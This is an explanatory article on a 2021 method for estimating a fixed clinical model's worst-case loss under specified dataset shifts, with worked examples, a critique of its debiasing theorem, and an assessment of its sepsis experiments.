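# Suchi Saria's work on evaluating model robustness and stability to dataset shift

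## What does the method ask about a model, and how does a user specify a shift?

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2021), a machine-learning paper by Adarsh Subbaswamy, Roy Adams and Suchi Saria, presents a method for estimating how badly a fixed prediction model could perform if its setting changed. A user specifies which part of the setting may change and by how much, and the method estimates the model's average loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) under the most damaging change within those limits. The method uses only existing test data, so the user doesn't need data from a new setting.

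Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to build a model and the data the model is applied to. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), a study of hospital records, defines it formally as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between training and test data, which can happen when a model moves to another site.

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, history and lab results. In the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors order a certain blood test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The order therefore helps predict the disease even before the result comes back, and the model learns that association. Other hospitals see the same disease, and perhaps similar patients, but may order the test differently. An order is much less informative where almost everyone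 gets the test, and where doctors rarely order it, the model usually lacks an input on which its accuracy depended.

*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2023) illustrates the hazard with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A model learns to link doctors' orders for a lactate test with a high chance of sepsis, then performs worse if a new policy calls for more frequent tests. Doctors still order tests selectively, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists orders prompted by clinical suspicion among the main biases in its hospital data.

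Failures of this general kind have occurred in hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Saria co-signed, describes a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems. The University of Michigan Hospital switched it off in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the patient population and the alert began to give false alarms. The letter describes this as an extreme case. For subtler cases, the letter's supplement cites research on predictive models in which the timing of the order mattered more than the result for up to 86% of lab tests.

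Ordinary testing cannot reveal such a weakness. Developers usually split one dataset in two, train the model on one part and measure its errors on the other. As Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) noted in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, both parts come from the same distribution by default. The held-out patients saw the same doctors, who ordered tests by the same habits, so a model that exploits those habits will score well on these patients too. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, which reuse a dataset in more elaborate ways, rest on the same assumption. All of these methods measure internal validity, meaning performance on the distribution that produced the data. A hospital adopting the model needs to know about its external validity, meaning its performance somewhere else.

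*Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, describes testing a model on data from several other hospitals as the main existing approach, then lists its limits. If nobody can say exactly how the hospitals differ, or if they differ too little, good results at all of them are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next one. A developer could collect datasets that differ in a planned way, but this is often prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a lender cannot ethically force customers to change their spending to test a loan model.

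Subbaswamy and Adams, equal first authors, worked at Johns Hopkins University. Saria, the senior author, worked there and at Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company. The National Science Foundation's introduction to a lecture by Saria listed Saria as John C. Malone Associate Professor, with posts in computer science, statistics and health policy. The paper on the method uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI and helped fund the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, as its example of a user. The three authors imagine a third-party reviewer who receives a finished model and has to judge whether it will be safe at hospitals with different ordering habits. The reviewer cannot retrain the model and may know little about how it works. The method suits such a reviewer because it needs only a test dataset with known outcomes and the model's prediction for each case.

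### Dividing the variables

The central idea comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst distribution in a set. The set typically contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. This training also gives the model some protection against the other distributions in the set.

As in DRO, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider the worst-case distribution, but they measure a fixed model's loss on it instead of training a model. They also define the set of possible distributions differently. Much of the earlier DRO work let the whole joint distribution of inputs and outcomes change, or the distribution of all the inputs together, so a user couldn't test a change in doctors' decisions without also letting the patients change. The 2021 method allows a conditional shift, which is a change in how some variables are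 distributed given others, such as who gets a test given age and disease.

To specify one, the user sorts every variable in the data, inputs and outcome alike, into three sets:

- Z, the immutable variables, whose distribution the user holds fixed;
- W, the mutable variables, whose distribution given Z the user allows to change;
- V, all the remaining variables.

For a question about test ordering, W is a yes-or-no variable recording whether the doctor ordered the test. Z contains the patient information that affects the decision, such as age and disease status. The test result and anything else in the record go into V. For a question about a change in the patient population, the user would put demographics and medical history into W and leave Z empty.

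The division splits the data distribution P into three factors:

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

In the ordering example, P(Z) describes who the patients are, P(W | Z) describes which of them get the test, and P(V | W, Z) describes everything else about a patient of a given kind who did or did not get it. The shift replaces the middle factor with a new one, Q(W | Z), and leaves the others untouched:

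P(V | W, Z) · Q(W | Z) · P(Z)

Holding the first factor fixed is a strong assumption. Suppose a hospital starts testing patients with milder symptoms, and Z contains no measure of symptoms. Its tested patients will then differ from those in the data, even among people of the same age and disease status, so P(V | W, Z) will change along with the ordering policy. The user can avoid this by including in Z all the information doctors use to decide whom to test.

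### The worst case of a given size

With no limit on Q, the worst case would unrealistically put every patient in whichever group the model handles worst. The user therefore also sets a sample proportion, 1−α, which is the share of the data kept in the worst-case subsample. A smaller share means a larger shift. There is no shift at 1−α = 1, while at 1−α = 0.5 the method looks for the worst half of the data, subject to rules about how it may choose that half.

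The choice depends on the conditional expected loss, μ(W, Z), which is the model's average loss among cases with the same values of W and Z. Let h(W, Z) be the fraction of such cases that the subsample keeps. The worst-case risk is then

R(α) = the maximum over h of E[ h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z) ] / (1−α)

subject to two constraints:

0 ≤ h(W, Z) ≤ 1, and E[ h(W, Z) | Z = z ] = 1−α for every value z.

Here E is an average over the original data. The first constraint lets the subsample include all, part or none of each case. The second constraint makes the subsample keep the same share of patients at every value of Z, so Z has the same distribution in the subsample as in the full data. For example, if the subsample keeps half of all patients, it keeps half of the 40-year-olds with the disease and half of the 70-year-olds without it. The result is the worst (1−α)-subsample, and the worst-case risk is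 the model's expected loss on it.

The constraints also limit how far the new distribution can depart from the old one. Each kept case gets the weight 1/(1−α), so no value of W can become more than 1/(1−α) times as common among patients with the same Z. When 1−α = 0.5, it can become at most twice as common. In DRO terms, the set of possible distributions contains every Q(W | Z) within this limit. Subbaswamy and colleagues chose this measure of distance, known as conditional value at risk, over several alternatives partly because a reviewer can picture "the worst subsample of a given size."

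The paper's first example has two numerical inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line, although the true boundary is wavy. If the distribution of both inputs may shift, the worst subsample consists of the misclassified points farthest from the classifier's line, wherever they lie. If only the distribution of X₂ given X₁ may shift, the worst subsample still contains high-loss points, but they must be spread evenly across the range of X₁ so that its distribution stays roughly the same.

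### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and doctors test 60 of the sick and 180 of the 900 who are well. Each wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0, so μ is an error rate. The model misses 20% of sick patients when it has a test result and 60% when it doesn't. It also treats a test order as a sign of illness, so it raises false alarms for 15% of the well patients who were tested and 2% of those who were not.

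| Group | Patients | μ | Kept if disease is fixed | Kept if disease may shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 60 | 0.20 | 10 | 60 |
| Sick, untested | 40 | 0.60 | 40 | 40 |
| Well, tested | 180 | 0.15 | 180 | 180 |
| Well, untested | 720 | 0.02 | 270 | 220 |
| Total patients | 1,000 | | 500 | 500 |
| Average loss | 0.0774 | | 0.1168 | 0.1348 |

On the full data, the model makes 12 + 24 + 27 + 14.4 = 77.4 errors on average, a loss of 0.0774. Let W be the test order, let Z be disease status, and set 1−α = 0.5. The subsample must then contain 50 of the 100 sick patients and 450 of the 900 well ones. Among the sick, the model does worst on the untested, so the subsample includes all 40 of them and 10 tested patients. It also includes all 180 well patients who were tested, because the model does worst on them among the well, and 270 who were not. The model makes 58.4 errors on average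 in these 500 patients, so the worst-case risk is 0.1168, about 50% higher than the original loss.

The subsample represents a hospital where testing has fallen from 60% to 20% among sick patients and risen from 20% to 40% among healthy ones. This would be a perverse way to order tests, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a worst case will be plausible. But prevalence is still 10%, so the whole increase in loss comes from the change in who gets tested.

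If the user moves disease status from Z to W and leaves Z empty, the subsample can take the patients with the highest μ regardless of diagnosis. It includes all 100 sick patients, which doubles prevalence from 10% to 20%, and the worst-case risk rises to 0.1348. Testing among the sick stays at 60%. More than half of the extra loss comes from prevalence, since doubling it without changing testing rates would raise the loss to 0.1088. A reviewer who wanted to measure the effect of ordering habits would therefore mostly be measuring the effect of a sicker population.

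Putting only the test order in W and leaving Z empty does not isolate the ordering policy either, although only the testing rate appears to change. In this example, a quarter of the tested patients are sick, against about 5% of the untested, and the shift preserves those proportions. The worst half of the data includes every tested patient, so prevalence rises to 14.7%, and the risk is 0.1043. To vary a decision while keeping the same mix of people, the user has to put the variables that describe those people in Z.

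At the other extreme, W could contain every variable, including the outcome, as in DRO over the joint distribution. The subsample could then be chosen patient by patient, so the worst half would contain all 77.4 errors and have a risk of 0.1548. Choosing on W and Z alone prevents this whenever V is not empty, because the subsample must include the model's successes and failures within each group in their usual proportions.

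### Covariate shift as a special case

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outcome's relation to them does not. A user can specify this shift by leaving Z empty and putting all the inputs X into W. That leaves only the outcome Y for V, so the original distribution is P(Y | X) · P(X), and the shift replaces P(X) with Q(X).

This remains a common working assumption. *TRACE* (2026), which examines the risk of replacing one model with another, calls it standard, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adopts it for evaluating a fixed model when some outcomes are missing. The latter uses input data from one target population to estimate performance there. Subbaswamy and colleagues have no target population, so they estimate worst-case performance.

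Their first figure plots patients' ages in the worst-case subsample for a real diagnostic model at 1−α = 0.6. The age distribution moves far from the observed one under covariate shift but stays close to it under a conditional shift in test ordering. As with prevalence in the invented example, the search for high loss will distort age when nothing holds it fixed.

### When a shift represents a change of policy

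A change in P(W | Z) does not always correspond to a change in what doctors do. Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in an appendix when it does. Suppose a diagram of causes and effects describes how the data arose, with no unrecorded common causes, and W is a single variable. If Z contains all the variables that W does not affect, directly or indirectly, then a shift in P(W | Z) is equivalent to replacing the rule that generates W. For a test order, Z must include whatever drives the decision and may include other things that precede it, but it must exclude the test result, which follows from the order. The appendix also gives a more complicated procedure for choosing Z when the data omit some common causes. In both cases, the user needs causal knowledge that the dataset does not supply.

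A user who specifies the wrong kind of shift can get an inaccurate estimate of a model's performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ways of estimating performance after an observed shift, using predictions of which users will abandon a service. Reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs gave accurate estimates when the mix of users had changed. But when a data fault had altered the recorded activity of the same users, reweighting had a substantially larger error than the baseline. Adjusting the recorded values instead did better than the baseline on the data fault, but much worse when users had really changed their behavior. The observed inputs alone did not identify which mechanism had changed.

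The 2021 method looks for a worst case, whereas those techniques estimate the effect of a shift that has already happened. Like them, it works by reweighting, so it can only change how often the recorded kinds of case occur. It cannot assess a fault that produces values absent from the test data, or a setting with events that the data never contain. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an emergency department's records cannot support a reliable estimate of how a model would perform in intensive care.

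## Can the worst case be estimated reliably from one dataset?

The invented example gave an error rate for every group of patients. A real test dataset contains only one loss per patient, which is either 0 or 1 if the loss counts wrong diagnoses. The conditional expected loss μ(W, Z) is an average over many patients with the same values of W and Z. If those variables take only a few values, a reviewer can average the losses in each group. But if they include exact age or a long medical history, hardly any two patients share the same values, and the reviewer has to fit a statistical model that predicts the loss from W and Z. Ranking patients by their own losses would avoid the fitting but overstate the risk, because a new testing policy cannot single out the patients whom the model happened to misdiagnose.

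### A cutoff at each value of Z

The definition of worst-case risk requires a search over every permitted way of choosing the subsample. Subbaswamy and colleagues replace the search with an equivalent formula, known as the dual:

R(α) = E[ (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1−α) + η(Z) ]

The subscript plus sign turns negative values into 0. The new quantity, η(Z), is the α-quantile of μ among patients with the same Z. Apart from ties, a share 1−α of those patients have a μ above this cutoff. The worst-case subsample consists of all patients above the cutoff for their Z. Because it includes the same share of patients at every value of Z, the distribution of Z stays fixed.

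In the example 1−α is 0.5, so η is the median of μ. Of the 100 sick patients, 60 have a μ of 0.20 and 40 have a μ of 0.60, so the median is 0.20. The other 40 exceed the median by 0.40, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.40 / 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.52. Among the 900 well patients the median is 0.02, and the 180 who had the test exceed it by 0.13, so the formula gives 0.2 × 0.13 / 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.072. Sick patients are 10% of the total, so the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.072 = 0.1168, the same as the direct count.

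The correct η also minimizes the formula. A cutoff of 0.30 for the sick would give 0.54, and one of 0.10 would give 0.62. A reviewer can therefore find η by minimization, using the same calculation as quantile regression, a standard technique for fitting a chosen quantile instead of an average.

### The Worst-Case Sampler

The estimation procedure, which the paper calls the Worst-Case Sampler, has five steps:

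1. Split the test data into K parts, or folds. The sepsis experiments use ten.
2. Hold out one fold. On the others, fit one helper model, μ̂, that predicts the loss from W and Z, and a second, η̂, that predicts the cutoff from Z.
3. Mark each patient in the held-out fold whose μ̂ is above η̂. Let ĥ be 1 for marked patients and 0 for the rest.
4. For each patient in that fold, with observed loss ℓ, compute (μ̂ − η̂)₊ / (1−α) + η̂ + ĥ · (ℓ − μ̂) / (1−α).
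5. Repeat for every fold, and average the results over all patients.

Almost any regression method can serve as a helper model. For the sepsis data, Subbaswamy and colleagues fitted μ with kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve to the data, and η with a quantile regression that allowed age to have a nonlinear effect. The folds ensure that no helper model scores patients it was trained on. A flexible model partly fits the chance errors in its training data, so without the split it would tend to mark patients whose errors were large only by chance.

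The first two terms in step 4 are the dual formula with fitted values in place of true ones. Using only these terms would give a plug-in estimate, which would be distorted by errors in the helper models. Estimates from machine-learning methods converge slowly to the true values as the dataset grows, and most of these methods pull predictions toward the average to avoid overfitting.

The third term corrects for this. Suppose μ̂ estimates the error rate of untested sick patients as 0.70 when it is 0.60, and everything else is right. The plug-in estimate for the sick rises from 0.52 to 0.60. But the observed losses of the marked patients average 0.10 less than predicted, and these patients are 40% of the sick. The third term therefore contributes −0.10 × 0.4 / 0.5 = −0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.52.

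This works because μ̂ cancels out for a marked patient, which reduces the expression in step 4 to η̂ + ĥ · (ℓ − η̂) / (1−α). The predicted losses are then used only to choose the cutoffs and the marked patients. If the marks cover exactly a share 1−α of patients at each value of Z, η̂ also cancels on average, leaving the mean observed loss of the marked patients.

The correction comes from double/debiased machine learning, a technique Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) had already applied it to a similar problem, estimating the effect of a treatment in the worst-off subpopulation of a given size.

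### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test cases, so halving the error takes four times the data. A reviewer who knew the true μ and η would get the same rate. The theorem also shows that the errors approach a normal distribution, so a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√N, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the patient-level values from step 4.

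The helper models may converge more slowly than the estimate itself, but the largest error in μ̂ and the largest gap between η̂ and the true quantile of μ̂ must both shrink faster than N^(−1/3). When N is 10,000, N^(−1/3) is about 0.046, while the estimate's own rate, N^(−1/2), is 0.01. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite some neural networks as methods that can meet this condition. It is still demanding because it applies to the largest error anywhere, including among rare kinds of patient. A reviewer cannot check it directly. The theorem also requires μ to have a positive density at the cutoff, so its values must be spread continuously there rather than concentrated on a few numbers.

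The worst case is harder to estimate for larger shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance formula contains the factor 1/(1−α)² and warn that a large shift may need a large dataset. This factor grows as α increases, but the smaller number of marked patients offsets part of the growth. If losses vary about as much in a small subsample as in a large one, the variance grows roughly as 1/(1−α). Reducing the subsample proportion, 1−α, from 0.5 to 0.1 then requires about five times as much data for the same precision.

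The confidence interval does not account for mistakes about which patients to mark, and those mistakes lower the estimate. The worst case is the highest average loss over all permitted subsamples, so no other permitted subsample can have a higher one. If μ̂ wrongly ranked tested sick patients as the harder cases, the sampler would mark 50 of them and estimate the risk among the sick as 0.20 instead of 0.52. Such mistakes are most likely for severe shifts, where the worst subsample may consist of rare patients about whom the helper model has little information. They would lead a safety reviewer to underestimate the risk in the most dangerous setting.

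### The dispute over debiasing

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, reject the theorem as it appears in the text Subbaswamy and colleagues published in 2021, not the 2020 version. Their paper covers the case where Z is empty, so η is a single number. It expands a 2021 conference paper of the same title and replaces the plug-in estimator with a debiased one. Namkoong also co-wrote the work on treatment effects that Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted.

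The objection is that the disputed estimator has two fitted quantities, μ̂ and η̂, and so needs a correction for errors in both, but the third term corrects only for μ̂. Jeong and Namkoong keep the minimization over η inside the formula instead of treating η as a separate quantity, and the second quantity they fit is the indicator of who belongs to the worst subpopulation. Li and colleagues conclude that Subbaswamy and colleagues misapplied this idea, that Theorem 1 is erroneous and that the estimator "does not appear debiased." They single out only one step of the proof, which uses Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating the result of an optimization, although the formula in question contains no optimization.

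Differentiation can test the main claim. An estimator is debiased if small errors in its helper models have no first-order effect on its expected value, a property called Neyman orthogonality. For given helper models, the expected value of the disputed estimator is

E[ η̂ + ĥ · (μ − η̂) / (1−α) ], where ĥ = 1 if μ̂ > η̂ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that μ̂ is exactly right. A small increase in η̂ at some value of Z then changes the expected value there at the rate 1 − P(μ > η̂ | Z)/(1−α). At the true cutoff η, this probability equals 1−α, so the rate is zero. The rate is zero there because the true η minimizes the dual formula, which is smooth and therefore flat at its minimum, so η̂ needs no correction term of its own.

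Now suppose η̂ is right and μ̂ is slightly wrong. The error matters only if it moves patients across the cutoff. Those patients have a μ almost equal to η, so marking them or leaving them out makes almost no difference, and this derivative is zero too.

For example, suppose μ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among patients with the same Z, and 1−α is 0.5. The true cutoff is then 0.5, and the true worst-case risk is 0.75.

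| Error in the helper models | Plug-in estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| μ̂ too high by 0.10 | 0.8600 | 0.7400 |
| μ̂ too high by 0.01 | 0.7601 | 0.7499 |
| η̂ too high by 0.10 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 |
| η̂ too high by 0.01 | 0.7501 | 0.7501 |

When the error in μ̂ falls tenfold, the plug-in estimate's bias falls about tenfold and the corrected estimate's bias falls about a hundredfold. When the error in η̂ falls tenfold, the bias falls a hundredfold even without the correction.

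The objection to the estimator itself therefore looks mistaken. The rival estimators are also nearly the same when Z is empty. Li and colleagues minimize over η again on the held-out fold, while Subbaswamy and colleagues keep the cutoff they fitted on the other folds. Both use the same correction term and assume the same N^(−1/3) rates. The two papers also give the same formula for the limiting distribution, so it is hard to see how one theorem could be right about it and the other wrong.

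The criticism of the proof is stronger. The appeal to Danskin's theorem is out of place, but direct differentiation makes it unnecessary. The 2020 version also has mismatched signs in its orthogonality argument. A later version corrects them, though the expression equals zero with either set of signs. Both versions use α in the proof where the main text uses 1−α.

A more serious gap concerns the density of μ. The proof uses lemmas from Jeong and Namkoong, whose problem has one cutoff, and applies them to a separate cutoff at every value of Z. Theorem 1 requires only that the density at each cutoff be positive, so μ could cluster ever more tightly around the cutoff at some values of Z, and a tiny error in μ̂ would then move many patients across it. Li and colleagues rule this out in their own theorem by requiring a bounded density. With one such bound for all values of Z, the bias is at most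 proportional to the square of the helper models' errors. It then shrinks faster than N^(−2/3) and becomes negligible compared with the 1/√N sampling error.

Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print, and Li and colleagues do not list the other errors they found, so the published disagreement remains open. The derivative shows only whether small errors have a first-order effect, not whether the helper models are accurate enough in a particular dataset. That accuracy is harder to achieve when Z is not empty, because η is then a whole function to fit.

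### Yes-or-no variables

A test order violates the density condition. In the 1,000-patient example, μ takes only two values among the sick, so the dual formula has a sharp corner at its minimum, η = 0.20, instead of a flat bottom. Even with a perfect μ̂, setting the cutoff 0.01 too high adds 0.002 to the estimate for the sick, and setting it 0.01 too low adds 0.01. The bias is therefore proportional to the error in the cutoff rather than to the square of that error.

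In an appendix, Subbaswamy and colleagues smooth the corner by adding a random number between 0 and a small ε to each predicted loss, which breaks ties. With the right cutoff, the sampler marks all 40 untested sick patients and, on average, the 10 tested ones with the largest random numbers, as the definition requires. They prove that the noise changes the worst-case risk by at most ε, which they set to 0.00001 in the sepsis experiments.

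But noise that small rounds off the corner only over a width of 0.00001. The theorem's protection applies once the helper models' errors are smaller than that, and with 10,000 test cases they are likely to be far larger. A larger ε would protect against larger errors, but the noise itself could then introduce more bias. In the invented example, leaving the corner sharp has little effect, because the sick are a tenth of all patients and an error of 0.01 in their cutoff shifts the overall risk by at most 0.001.

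## What did the sepsis experiments show?

Taking the part of their imagined FDA reviewer, Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis from emergency department records.

The records cover 278,947 patient visits over four years to Hospital A, the paper's name for a hospital in the researchers' health network. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of the visits. The 17 features are age, gender, and the minimum, maximum and median of five measurements: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, white blood cell count and lactate. Other inputs record whether doctors ordered each lab test. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation and trained the models on the rest.

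W is the record of test orders, and Z contains disease status, age and gender. The results mainly concern lactate, which Hospital A's doctors measured in 11% of visits, compared with 73% for white blood cell counts.

The loss counts wrong diagnoses, so the paper reports its results as accuracy, which is an insensitive measure for a rare disease. A model that never predicted sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A while missing every case. Because Z includes disease status, sepsis patients also make up 2.1% of every worst-case subsample. If a model went from missing half of the cases to missing all of them, its accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point.

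The records of sepsis patients end when sepsis begins, while those of other patients continue until discharge. An alert in clinical use has to work before discharge, so the accuracy figures measure diagnosis after the fact and may not hold in live use.

### The classical and robust models

Both models are random forests, each combining the votes of 1,000 decision trees. The researchers tuned the settings for the classical model and reused them for the robust one. The classical model learned from the unaltered patient data, so it could treat a test order as a sign of sepsis. The researchers trained the robust model with the "surgery estimator," which Subbaswamy and colleagues introduced in 2019 to remove that kind of dependence.

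The 2019 paper explains the idea with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smokers often take aspirin because of their risk of heart disease, and the data do not record smoking, so aspirin use becomes a sign of cancer. This link would change at a hospital with a different prescribing policy. But dropping aspirin from the model would waste information, because aspirin relieves chest pain and can hide this symptom. The surgery estimator keeps the effect of aspirin on pain and discards what the prescription reveals about the patient. It predicts as if someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking. The estimator gets its name because this is equivalent to cutting the arrows that lead into aspirin use in a diagram of causes and effects.

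For sepsis, the researchers did this by reweighting the training data. They fitted a logistic regression that gives the probability of each patient's test orders, given disease status, age and gender. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the orders that the patient actually had, so patients whom doctors treated unusually count for more. Applied to the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, the weights work out as follows:

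| Group | Patients | Probability of the order decision | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 60 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 100 |
| Sick, untested | 40 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 100 |
| Well, tested | 180 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 900 |
| Well, untested | 720 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 900 |

After weighting, 10% of patients are sick whether or not they had the test, so knowing that a test was ordered no longer helps predict the disease, though knowing its result still can.

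This stability can reduce accuracy. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the surgery estimator had a higher error than ordinary regression in settings close to the training data, but a much lower error in settings far from it. They also predicted bicycle rentals in one season using data from the other three. The surgery estimator had the lowest average error of four methods in three of eight tests, but in one test its squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression.

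The estimator also depends on a causal diagram that the researchers had to assume for the sepsis data. In their diagram, test orders depend on disease status and demographics but not on vital signs. Doctors presumably do respond to a fever or a racing heart, and they don't yet know who has sepsis when they order tests. The evaluation relies on the same assumption, because Z also leaves out vital signs. It therefore tests the robust model against the kind of shift it was trained to handle, and could not reveal a mistake in the diagram.

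### A check against a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the classical model to 96,574 visits at Hospital B to see whether the estimates resemble performance in a real new setting. Doctors there ordered lactate tests in 23% of visits, about twice the rate at Hospital A. Doctors at the two hospitals ordered white blood cell counts at almost the same rate, and their patients were very similar in age.

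The researchers then had to decide how large a shift Hospital B represents. The ordering rate in the classical model's worst subsamples rises as the subsamples shrink, reaching 23% at 1−α = 0.39. They therefore expected accuracy at Hospital B to be at least the worst-case accuracy at that proportion. The actual accuracy was lower than at Hospital A, roughly equal to the estimated worst case, and well within that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

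The close match is encouraging because the method estimated the curve without data from Hospital B, but the comparison is a weak test. A worst case is a lower limit, so an accuracy far above it would have been just as consistent with the method. The match is also slightly surprising, because the model should do better at Hospital B than in its worst case unless doctors there order tests in nearly the most damaging way.

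A difference in prevalence may explain part of the match. Sepsis occurred in 2.8% of visits at Hospital B, so the distribution of Z was not quite fixed. If the model misses half of all sepsis cases and raises few false alarms, the additional cases alone would lower its accuracy by about 0.35 percentage points. Correcting for this would raise Hospital B's accuracy above the estimated worst case, where the method predicts it should be. But the change in test ordering would then have caused less of the observed decline.

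The interval is also wide for an effect of this size. At 1−α = 0.39, the subsample contains 3,900 patients. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for a sample of that size with an error rate near 2% would extend about 0.4 points in each direction.

The average ordering rate also does not determine whether Hospital B lies within the permitted set of shifts. At 1−α = 0.39, testing can become at most 2.6 times as common among patients with the same age, gender and disease status. If the rate doubled overall but quadrupled in one of these groups, Hospital B would fall outside the set.

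Finally, the check covers one model at one hospital, which is in the same network as Hospital A. Hospitals in a network often share record systems and clinical protocols, so a hospital outside the network could differ in more than its rate of lactate testing.

### Three uses for a reviewer

The researchers next compared the stability of the two models by using the method to evaluate each on its own worst subsamples. The robust model's advantage grew as the subsamples shrank, but the difference was statistically significant only at 1−α of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, a subsample has 1,000 patients, about 21 of whom have sepsis. The comparison supports the claim that the reweighting worked as intended, but it gives a reviewer little reason to prefer the robust model for moderate shifts.

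They then compared the classical model with qSOFA, a quick bedside score based on respiratory rate, blood pressure and alertness. They measured the accuracy of both on the classical model's worst subsamples, which favors qSOFA. The classical model was still significantly more accurate at every sample proportion, and they concluded that it is safe relative to the standard of care.

Accuracy is too weak a measure to support that conclusion. *Sepsis incidence, suspicion, prediction and mortality in emergency medical services* (2024) reports how qSOFA performed in 4,503 ambulance patients, of whom 78 (1.7%) had sepsis. The score flagged 23.1% of the patients with sepsis and 3.4% of those without it. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 95%, but never predicting sepsis would have been 98.3% accurate. Across the 22 studies from low- and middle-income countries pooled in *Sepsis screening tools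 in resource-limited settings* (2026), qSOFA flagged 51% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. With those rates and Hospital A's prevalence, its accuracy would be only about 82%, although it would find more than twice the share of sepsis cases that it found in the ambulance study.

A model can beat qSOFA on accuracy by raising fewer alarms. The comparison does not show whether the classical model finds as many sepsis patients as qSOFA, let alone more. A reviewer could address this within the method by choosing a loss that penalizes a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm.

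qSOFA is also now a dated baseline. The 2026 edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommends any of four other scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool for hospital patients. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, qSOFA is less sensitive.

The third use was to find the conditions in which the classical model does badly. For each worst subsample, Subbaswamy and colleagues calculated the correlation between sepsis and test orders. The correlation fell as the subsamples shrank. They concluded that the model would perform worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

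The invented hospital shows the same pattern. The correlation between sickness and testing falls from 0.28 in the full data to −0.12 in the worst half, which has many sick patients who weren't tested and many healthy patients who were.

The analysis is more useful than a single accuracy figure to a reviewer writing a warning label, because a hospital can check how selectively it tests. But the ordering rate rises in the same subsamples where the correlation falls, and the analysis cannot separate the two. It therefore does not show how the model would perform at a hospital that tests more patients but is just as selective.

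### Why the preprint reached a different verdict

In a preprint posted in October 2020, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same hospitals and the same two models, but they were more critical of the classical model than in the published paper.

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety | Accuracy of always predicting the majority class | No fixed threshold; comparison with qSOFA |
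| Highest plausible ordering rate | 50%, at α = 0.79 | None set |
| Position of Hospital B | α = 0.53 | α = 0.61 |
| Classical model | Below the threshold past α = 0.65 | Safe under a wide range of ordering patterns |
| Robust model | Above the threshold throughout the plausible range | Significantly better than the classical model only at α of 0.9 or more |
| Covariate shift | Both models fail | Not included |

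The preprint set its safety threshold at the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common outcome, which here means never predicting sepsis. By that standard, the classical model became unsafe within the range of plausible ordering rates, but the robust model did not. The published version dropped the threshold and emphasized that even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. It described the classical model as "safe to use under a wide range of test ordering patterns."

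The two versions also convert ordering rates to values of α differently. The preprint's figures are consistent with calculating the smallest shift that could produce a given rate. Under the 1/(1−α) limit, a rise from 11% to 23% requires an α of at least 1 − 0.11/0.23, or about 0.52, and a rise from 11% to 50% requires at least 0.78. Rounding in the published rates would explain the small differences from the preprint's 0.53 and 0.79.

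The 2021 paper instead uses the ordering rate observed in the worst subsample, which reaches 23% only at α = 0.61. If that subsample included every tested patient, its ordering rate would be 0.11/0.39, or 28%. Since the rate is 23%, the subsample must leave out about a fifth of the tested patients, presumably because the model diagnoses many of them well or because the rules on Z limit how many can be included.

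The later mapping assigns Hospital B a larger shift and therefore a lower worst-case accuracy, which the hospital's actual accuracy can more easily exceed. The preprint had already reported that the estimate matched the accuracy at Hospital B. If the same accuracy can match the curve at both positions, then probably either the curve is fairly flat there or the interval is wide.

The mappings also affect the case for the robust model. On the preprint's scale, the plausible range ends at 1−α = 0.21, but the published paper finds a significant difference between the models only at 0.1 or less. The preprint's distinction between a safe model and an unsafe one therefore depended on their estimates falling on opposite sides of a threshold, at values of 1−α where the published paper finds no significant difference between them.

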